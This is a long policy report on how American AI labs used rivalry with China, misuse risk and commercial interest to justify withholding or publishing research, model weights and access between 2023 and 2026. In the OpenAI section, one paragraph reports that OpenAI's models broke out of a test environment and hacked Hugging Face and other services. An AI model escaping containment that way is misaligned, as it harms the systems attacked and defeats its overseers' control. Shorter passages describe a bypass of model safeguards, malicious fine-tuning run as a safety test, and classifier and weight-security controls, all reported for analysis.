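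The same companies also replied together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Response* (2025), dated the day after OpenAI's submission, named the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum asked for better science on testing models, continued government tests and cooperation with foreign safety institutes. It did not mention China, and came closest when it wrote that more testing would help the government understand how others might use foreign models.

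The Forum's reply shows that companies could address the Trump administration in March 2025 without presenting AI as a contest with the CCP. But it doesn't follow that this reply gave the members' real view and that their separate replies were rhetoric. The Forum exists to work on severe risks, and it had to write something that both Meta and Anthropic could accept.

### What the Action Plan adopted

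In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended that the government help leading AI developers protect their technology from hackers, insiders and other threats. The help would come from the defence and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for roughly this, in more specific terms. The plan did not require labs to meet a particular security standard.

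The AI Action Plan was more enthusiastic about open models. Officials wrote that these help start-ups, academics and organisations with data too sensitive to send to a supplier, and that they have geostrategic value because they could become global standards. The government would support open models but leave each developer to decide whether to publish. This was close to OpenAI's view that America needed both open and closed models, and Meta could be content with it too.

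The plan contained no instruction to publish less, so labs were free to follow their existing policies. A lab that later published less and cited national security was acting on its own judgment.

### OpenAI's filing of October 2025

On 27 October, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House office again. He welcomed the plan's recognition that America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. Most of his submission was about energy. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, and asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year to close this "electron gap".

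Lehane still presented China as the rival, but he described a different threat. He mentioned the People's Republic seven times, always in connection with electricity, manufacturing, raw materials or its goal of leading in AI. He did not mention the CCP or DeepSeek, or ask for help against the theft of model weights. If Chinese theft had been OpenAI's main concern in March, it is odd that OpenAI did not raise it seven months later. OpenAI may have seen no need to repeat its March requests, because the plan had partly granted them.

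Lehane also made two smaller requests that are more relevant to secrecy. One was to exempt sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily share with CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. Without the exemption, a lab might hesitate to show the government something that a competitor or journalist could ask to see. His stated reason was to encourage cooperation, and he did not mention foreign spies.

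Lehane also asked for clearer export rules on safety research. US law can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national inside the country as an export. He feared that labs would have to wait for licences before vetted staff could test models for dangerous knowledge about weapons. Rules that keep information from foreigners can therefore slow work meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI had not discussed this drawback when they wrote about stronger controls in March.

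### Whether any filing defends publishing less

| Filing | Threat named | What needs protection | Main requests | Reason for disclosing or publishing less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2023 | Dangerous abilities, malicious users | Information labs give the government | Licences for the most capable models | None |
| Anthropic, June 2023 | Misuse, theft, racing | Weights and trade secrets | Confidential register of training runs, outside testing | Compulsory disclosure could speed up racing by developers or hostile states |
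| OpenAI, March 2024 | State hackers, catastrophic misuse | The ability to cut off abusers | Flexible policy, better science of risk | With published weights, abusers escape monitoring |
| Meta, March 2024 | Foreign models becoming the norm | America's lead in open models | Few restrictions on open weights | Privacy, voice impersonation and cost, for particular items |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Adversaries, smuggling, biological misuse | Weights and the value of chip controls | Intelligence channels, tighter chip controls, limits on exporting some weights | None; labs should share more |
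| OpenAI, March 2025 | The CCP, espionage | America's lead, weights, chip designs | Threat intelligence, protection from state laws, use of copyrighted data | None |
| Google, March 2025 | Competitors, adversaries | Trade secrets and safeguards | Energy, limits on compulsory disclosure | Disclosure could help people copy products or break safeguards |
| Meta, March 2025 | Chinese models setting the standard | Open American models | No export controls on open models | None; it argued for publishing weights |
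| Frontier Model Forum, March 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks | Frontier models | Government testing, better measurement | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | China's lead in electricity | Technical data shared with CAISI | 100 gigawatts a year, fewer regulations | Confidentiality would encourage labs to cooperate with CAISI |

None of these companies told the government that they had published less research, or should, because China would use it. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta defended withholding particular things, mainly on the grounds that they could be misused. Anthropic in 2023 and Google in 2025 made a narrower argument, for limits on what the law could force them to reveal. In the 2025 filings that discuss China most, the companies cite it to justify power plants, chip controls, copyright exceptions and better security.

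One innocent explanation for the gap is that the labs had little reason to defend their secrecy to the government. Companies write to the government when they want it to do something or to leave them alone. American labs didn't need permission to stop publishing papers, and no agency had proposed making them publish their methods in full. Their explanations to staff and researchers, who did lose something when a paper stayed unpublished, are a better place to look for a defence of secrecy.

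## Tighter rules on papers, staff and customers in 2025

Between April and September 2025, four tighter rules at the labs became public. Google DeepMind held back papers, OpenAI closed projects to most of its own staff, and Anthropic restricted dangerous answers and, later, a group of customers. Each rule took something away from somebody, so the lab's stated reason can be compared with the rule's effect. Another test is whether American academics lost access. Shutting them out makes sense for a lab that fears competitors, because academics publish what they learn, but not for one that fears only a rival state.

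| Rule | What the lab withheld | From whom | Reason | Whether US academics lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, reported April 2025 | Some papers on generative AI, for six months or for good | Everyone outside the company | Competition, according to staff | Yes |
| OpenAI, reported July 2025 | Code, data and plans of sensitive projects | Employees outside each project | Theft by Chinese rivals, according to people close to the company | No, they had no such access before |
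| Anthropic, May 2025 | Help with biological weapons, and the weights of Claude Opus 4 | Users without an exemption, and most thieves | Misuse | Only to a narrow class of answers, unless Anthropic exempted them |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Use of its models | Companies under the control of China and some other states | National security | No |

### Google DeepMind's delayed papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some it considered strategically sensitive. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the embargo applied to generative AI, which includes models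 such as Gemini. Since 2023 Google had reportedly made researchers wait to publish until it had turned their work into products.

DeepMind blocked some papers from publication altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these papers contained sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

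These papers have little in common except that publishing them might hurt Google. A new training technique would help a rival build a better model, while a test that Gemini failed would mostly embarrass Google. DeepMind reportedly kept quiet about other companies' flaws because it did not want to appear "hostile", though it could have cited the risk of misuse, since people might exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it.

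The scientists said the rules were meant to protect DeepMind's competitive edge, and Márquez names OpenAI as the kind of rival the company had in mind. In its reply, DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it remained committed to publishing research. In these accounts, neither staff nor the company cites China or safety as the reason. The Next Web mentions DeepSeek among DeepMind's competitors, but as background.

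At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner assumed, a lab that kept all its new methods secret for six months would have an advantage worth about 1.8 times the computing power (10^0.25). Withholding a single paper would be worth much less. A constant six-month delay would also hold back Chinese labs, so the embargo's purpose can't be inferred from its length. DeepMind's decision to make American universities wait as long as everyone else is more informative.

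One current researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper "for general use now". Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, feared that DeepMind would be less willing to release projects as important as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Her example is less convincing, because the reported embargo was on generative AI and AlphaFold does not compete with ChatGPT.

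The policy may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that it was the direct reason some people left. Nolan cites the data company Zeki, which found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

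But the rules probably explain only a small part of the decline. Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is known for publishing its methods freely. Current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

Nolan does not report any relaxation of the rules by August 2026. That month, Jeff Dean, who had reportedly announced the 2023 policy, left to launch a start-up, and Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

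### OpenAI's closed projects

DeepMind's rules kept research from outsiders. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was also keeping more of its research from its own employees. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) lists the main measures:

- "Tenting", under which employees can see a project's code and data, or discuss it, only if the company has admitted them to that project.
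- Fingerprint scans at the entrance to sensitive labs.
- Internal systems that stay offline unless someone approves a connection, and some that are physically cut off from outside networks.
- Stricter vetting of staff.

OpenAI had used tenting for its o1 model. The Decoder explains that only employees with clearance could discuss o1 with the people working on it. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but said OpenAI had since begun to let more people see the parts they needed.

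Tenting reduces the risk of a leak by limiting how many people know a secret. If each person who knows it has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n people leaks it that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative p of 1%, that is almost 100% for 1,000 people but about 39% for 50. A company might therefore accept slower work in return for smaller groups, although tenting cannot keep a secret safe for many years.

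The link to China comes mainly from the Financial Times's anonymous sources. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* summarises their account that OpenAI had been improving its security since 2024 and sped this up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI itself told the newspaper that it was investing heavily in security and privacy "as we seek to lead the industry". It denied responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

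DeepSeek cannot fully explain OpenAI's tighter rules. OpenAI was already restricting knowledge of o1 to selected staff before R1 existed, and had appointed Nakasone to its board in the summer of 2024. Most of the measures, such as fingerprint scanners and offline computers, also would not have prevented the distillation OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI also adopted safeguards against a repeat of the DeepSeek case, but does not describe them.

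Tenting and offline systems are better suited to preventing theft by employees and hackers, whoever they work for. These measures resemble the first, milder stage of Aschenbrenner's proposals. A company valued at nearly $300 billion had enough commercial reason to adopt them, so they are consistent with a fear of Chinese spies but not strong evidence of it.

City AM warns that a company looking for Chinese spies may end up treating Silicon Valley's many engineers of Asian descent with more suspicion than their colleagues. The article identifies no such case at OpenAI. The stated reason for vetting matters because a company that worries about leaks to any competitor has less excuse for singling out staff by ancestry.

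American academics lost nothing, since they had never had access to OpenAI's internal projects. OpenAI was also paying some outsiders to work on security. It said in *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) that it had funded 28 research projects on subjects such as automated cyberdefence.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced new security protocols, this time to contain its own models rather than to prevent theft. Its models had broken out of a test environment the previous month and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks.

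### Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Its scaling policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but adopted the safeguards because it could not rule it out. The model had done better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested.

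Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of measures. The first restricts what users can get from the model. Separate AI models, called classifiers, read prompts and answers and block help with weapons, initially only biological ones. Anthropic aimed to stop long sequences of useful advice rather than single facts that anyone can look up. It acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions.

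Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations from some of this blocking. An organisation needed an existing relationship with Anthropic, proof that it was legitimate, basic security and a record of obeying the usage policy. A lab that fears misuse should set conditions like these. An American university could qualify, but a small research group new to Anthropic might not.

The company also did not specify in the report which weapons scenarios it considered most serious, "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". Unlike the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, this is the lab's own written explanation of why it withheld particular information.

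The second set of measures protects model weights. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, including the two-party control it had recommended in 2023. It did not claim it could stop every attacker.

| Attackers the ASL-3 security standard covers | Attackers it does not cover |
|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, activists, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing |
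| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees with no access to the systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and employees working for a state |

Anthropic had narrowed the last row only eight days before the announcement. Until then, its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision, but it meant the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to copy the weights. Two-party control should still make theft harder for them, but Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences against them were good enough.

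Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. In a hypothetical case, copying 1 terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours, which might be long enough for the company to notice. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary.

Anthropic left out the most capable states because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning fits the danger of a biological weapon, which a major power could build without Claude's help, better than the danger that China will catch up. The standard did not cover a Chinese state programme aimed at Anthropic, although the company had warned the White House two months earlier that a single theft could badly damage the export controls on chips.

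The requirements Anthropic set for itself in May 2025 followed from the misuse rationale, even though it was using the national-security rationale with officials. It may still have been concerned about Chinese spies. It said it would keep working on more sophisticated insider threats, and RAND's researchers thought no lab could withstand the most capable states without government help.

Anthropic has since rewritten its whole scaling policy, and the new versions called for more disclosure, at least on risk. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, added published safety goals and reports that quantify the risks of all the company's deployed models. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

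### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic explicitly gave China as a reason for restricting access to its services. Its terms already barred use in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies were getting around this through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations under the control of those countries, wherever they operated, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters there. The change also affected Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China was the only country Anthropic named.

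TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of who owns them. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstates the change by calling it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, since Anthropic already had such limits.

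The word "indirectly" leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns 60% of a firm in California. The Beijing company controls the Californian firm but owns only 36% of it (0.6 × 0.6). Anthropic did not explain how it would calculate indirect ownership. This probably matters little, because the ban covers any ownership structure that gives a restricted country control, and the 50% rule is only one example.

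Anthropic gave several reasons, which fall under more than one rationale. It said Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also said such companies might use Claude to build applications for the military, which this report counts as misuse by a state. Finally, they might distil Anthropic's models to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in America and allied countries. That last reason fits both the national-security and the commercial rationale, so even when Anthropic named China openly, it did not separate America's interests from its own.

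The cost to Anthropic makes its concern about China more credible. An executive discussed the effect on revenue with the Financial Times, and TRT World puts the potential impact in the hundreds of millions. Anthropic's announcement gave no figure, and outsiders cannot check the estimate. The Decoder reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. These firms develop their own models, so Anthropic was also refusing customers who might have used Claude to compete with it. Still, a lab that cared only about revenue would probably have tried to detect distillation and kept the other Chinese-owned customers.

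The rule depends on who owns an organisation, not on where its members were born. American academics therefore kept their access to Claude, as did Chinese students at American universities, but an American engineer at a Chinese-owned company in California could not use it for work. Of the four rules, only this one treats Americans and Chinese companies differently in the way we would expect if the motive were fear of China.

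In June 2026 the US government imposed a much broader restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Sherwood News reports that Anthropic then turned the models off for everyone, so American academics lost access too. Officials cited national security and told Anthropic that the specific problem was a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

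## Rivalry with China as a reason to release model weights, 2024 to 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models and cited competition with "autocratic AI" as a reason. Meta had defended open weights in much the same way in 2024. A month after OpenAI's release, Anthropic cited China as a reason for turning customers away. All three companies wanted America to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about what a lab should withhold to achieve that.

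The argument for publishing goes roughly like this:

1. Many developers and governments will build on models they can download, because these are cheap and keep data at home.
2. Their software, skills and technical standards will grow up around those models, which makes switching expensive.
3. The country that supplies the models therefore gains influence abroad.
4. Chinese companies publish good models.
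5. If American labs withhold theirs, they leave that influence to China.

Chinese users can download an American open-weight model as easily as anyone else, so those who argue for release also need a reason to think this does little harm.

### Meta's case for Llama

In an open letter in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for releasing model weights on the grounds that closed models would leak to China anyway. If so, withholding weights would keep them from American universities and start-ups but not from the Chinese state. Aschenbrenner also expected leaks, but he thought better security could stop them.

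Even if spies are as capable as Zuckerberg thought, a government that steals a model has reason to keep it secret and share it with few people, whereas every Chinese company can use a published model on the day it appears.

In November 2024 Meta made Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The data company Scale AI was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, predicted that a global standard for open AI models would emerge "whether the United States engages or not", as had happened with Linux and Android. He wanted American models to prevail over Chinese ones.

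Linux is an awkward example for him. Linus Torvalds started it in Finland, which has gained little power over other countries as a result. Android fits better, because Google still controls much of what happens to it after release.

That same month, Reuters reported that the Chinese military was interested in Llama too. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper in which six researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, adapted a Llama 2 model into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two researchers at a Chinese aircraft manufacturer had also used Llama 2 to work on strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

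Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and the company called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised. Meta could exempt American contractors from these terms, but it had few ways to enforce them against anyone else, including Chinese contractors, once anyone could download the model.

The case shows that military researchers in China wanted to use an American open model and could get one, but it is unclear whether Llama made the Chinese military noticeably stronger. The researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". She had an interest in playing the matter down, but Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not specify whether anyone was using it.

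### Meta's caution and OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year. By late July 2025 he was less committed to openness, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought Meta might be preparing to publish less. Zuckerberg's stated reason for caution was safety, not rivalry with China.

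OpenAI moved in the opposite direction within a week, publishing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's success and Meta's second thoughts about open models had increased fears that Chinese open models would dominate the world market.

OpenAI argued more clearly than Meta had that releasing weights would extend American influence. *Open weights and AI for all* (OpenAI, 2025) said that the country with the most widely adopted models "shapes the global standards that others follow", and called AI models a form of soft power. OpenAI hoped that free weights would encourage "swing states" to build on American technology. Its other, more practical reasons included serving customers whose data may not leave their country. It also said it had designed the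 release to fit American policy, since the White House had just endorsed open models in its Action Plan.

OpenAI disclosed much more about these models than about GPT-4. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the larger model has 36 layers and 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of which are active for any one token. It describes the training methods only in outline and gives little detail about the training data beyond a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company still kept its most valuable intellectual property hidden. A lab can win foreign users by publishing weights without publishing the methods behind them.

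Users of gpt-oss could also read the models' complete reasoning traces. When OpenAI hid o1's traces in 2024, it cited monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage. With gpt-oss, it addressed the first two concerns without hiding the traces. It had not trained them to look good, hoped researchers would use them to develop monitoring, and advised developers not to show them to ordinary users. Competitive advantage is therefore the best remaining explanation for why OpenAI hid the traces of its stronger models.

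The risk of misuse still limited what OpenAI was willing to publish. Before the release, its staff retrained gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, so that it would stop refusing dangerous requests. The retrained model still did not reach "high" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI said this result informed its decision to release. Although rivalry with China was a reason to publish, OpenAI did not discuss in either announcement whether the weights would help Chinese developers or the Chinese military.

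### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published its weights later that month. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the model was said to match, and sometimes beat, the most advanced American systems at a fraction of the cost. If American labs kept their best models closed, foreign developers could now download a good Chinese alternative.

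US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which the company denied. The White House reportedly considered adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes two camps in Washington. One wanted to restrict Chinese models because of security risks and stolen intellectual property, and the other warned that a ban would make software development more expensive. Fedasiuk wanted the government to punish labs that obtained American outputs by large-scale fraud, and to leave open models and ordinary distillation alone.

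OpenAI's position was unclear. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that he worried such models would deter investment in AI. He also suggested that the administration's best move was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models, but later said he had been predicting this rather than recommending it. David Sacks replied that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

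Yet OpenAI, Microsoft and Google signed a letter defending open models. In a separate letter, 179 start-ups and founders asked the government not to ban foreign models. Thorbecke notes in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* that Anthropic signed neither, and that many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Google can charge for hosting them.

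Moonshot had practical reasons to publish K3's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Moonshot may not have been trying to extend China's influence, although President Xi Jinping had promoted Chinese openness that month as a fairer alternative to closed American models. If the argument about adoption is right, China gains influence whatever Moonshot's motive was.

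An American ban would also not have covered the countries the argument is about. It would have protected OpenAI and Anthropic from competition with K3 at home, but a ministry in Jakarta could still have chosen K3. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had put no Chinese open-weight lab on the Entity List by 15 October, and describes a mixture of limits on public procurement, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

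### Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's essay

Earlier in 2026, Meta declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. On 10 August, two weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 1% as many as K3, and runs on a personal computer with one graphics card. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its licence, which was simpler than Llama's.

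Meta promised to release an open version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But according to The New York Times' *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, Zuckerberg did not say whether Meta would publish its next, more powerful model, known internally as Watermelon.

In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that America and its allies should lead in open-source AI. He complained that American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign labs do, and wanted the government to reduce those restrictions. He defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He opposed restrictions on foreign open models, arguing that they would leave Americans with worse AI.

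Other parts of the essay are harder to reconcile with publishing weights. Zuckerberg wrote that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has a good reason to keep its best model closed for at least two months. He also wanted to keep export controls on chips, but Anthropic's point that a stolen model undermines those controls applies equally to a model that Chinese labs download legally. Publishing weights is compatible with export controls only if American companies publish models that Chinese labs can already match. Chinese labs can almost certainly match Muse Glimmer, but they might not be able to match a frontier model.

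Rivalry with China does not explain Meta's changes of course very well. Meta cited the rivalry as a reason to release model weights in 2024, in March 2025 and again in August 2026, but withheld Muse Spark's weights in between. It said it closed that model for safety reasons, and pressure from better Chinese models may have helped to change its mind.

### Facts that would decide between openness and secrecy

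How much China would gain from an American model's weights depends mostly on how much better the model is than the best one Chinese users already have. Military researchers in China would gain almost nothing from Muse Glimmer, because they could use K3 instead. They would gain far more from the weights of the best closed American model. Both conclusions can therefore be right, for different models.

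Epoch AI's average lag of four months, or six to seven for cyber capabilities, suggests that a lab that waited about seven months before publishing a model's weights would usually give away little that other open models did not already offer. The lag could vary widely between skills, though, and published weights also reveal some of the methods behind them. Before deciding, a lab could test its model against the best Chinese one on military and scientific tasks.

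Adoption of open-weight models also may not bring much influence. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This is why Meta could not stop the Chinese military from using Llama, but it also limits what China can do with K3. The Chinese government cannot cut off a Brazilian bank that runs its own copy. Closed services give their home country more leverage, as foreign customers found in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to turn off two Claude models. Foreign governments may prefer open weights for this reason, but the supplier gains less power by providing them.

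Any remaining influence depends on whether users stay. Zuckerberg wrote that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given cost. If he is right, they will abandon an American model as soon as a better Chinese one appears, and early adoption is worth much less than his argument requires. Researchers could check this by tracking which models the same companies use over several years. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese open models already handle most of the world's AI workloads. That claim is hard to verify because nobody can count everything people run on their own computers, and it doesn't show how easily users would switch.

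It is also unclear how often Chinese spies steal the weights of closed models. If they do so regularly, secrecy is less effective and publishing weights does less harm. The evidence for regular theft still comes largely from anonymous sources, such as those the Harrises interviewed.

Finally, the case for American openness is weaker if China stops publishing its best models. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights of models that used at least 10^26 training operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but K3 exceeds the second. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*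 (Shivam, 2026) reports that it would not restrict foreigners' access through websites and apps.

The signs so far are mixed. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with Chinese state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have completed the registration process for releasing models openly. But Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. American limits on overseas computing may also slow the supply of Chinese models. A person familiar with Moonshot told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to computers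 abroad.

The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of the Chinese rules as still unsettled on 20 November. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, which Xi has described as a matter of national security. Like the American labs, Chinese officials are thus weighing the influence they gain from publishing models against the advantage they might keep by withholding them.

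## The distillation charge and the return of misuse arguments in 2026

In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, a charge American labs had been making against Chinese companies for a year and a half. OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek in January 2025 and renewed the charge in February 2026, the same month Anthropic joined in. By September, three US agencies were advising labs to change what they send to suspected copiers. This advice bears directly on secrecy because anyone who can use a model can train another one on its answers, and a lab can prevent that only by refusing customers or giving them less.

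### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged in February

On 12 February OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the CCP a letter with the subject "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI" (Mahmood). Taipei Times (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work with "new, obfuscated methods". The News quotes more specific claims that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically.

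OpenAI was more confident than in January 2025, when it was only reviewing indications of distillation. But the passages the press quoted describe conduct, not how much DeepSeek took or when. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It linked some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

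This is better evidence than OpenAI offered in 2025, because Anthropic explained how it identified the companies and gave a figure for each, though outsiders still cannot check the records. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek, the company OpenAI singled out, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges on Anthropic's service, less than 1% of the total, while MiniMax accounted for 13 million.

A small number of exchanges can still be useful. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. OpenAI had alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek used its models for grading too. Hiding a model's reasoning traces does not prevent either use.

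Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises a September report in which Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude, adding Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime to those it had already named.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported in February | Exchanges Anthropic reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
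| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The counts also mix different activities. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot passed off the answers as Kimi's. That deceives the customers whether or not the company trains on the answers.

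### How the US government took up the charge

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the government had information indicating that foreign entities "principally based in China" were engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).

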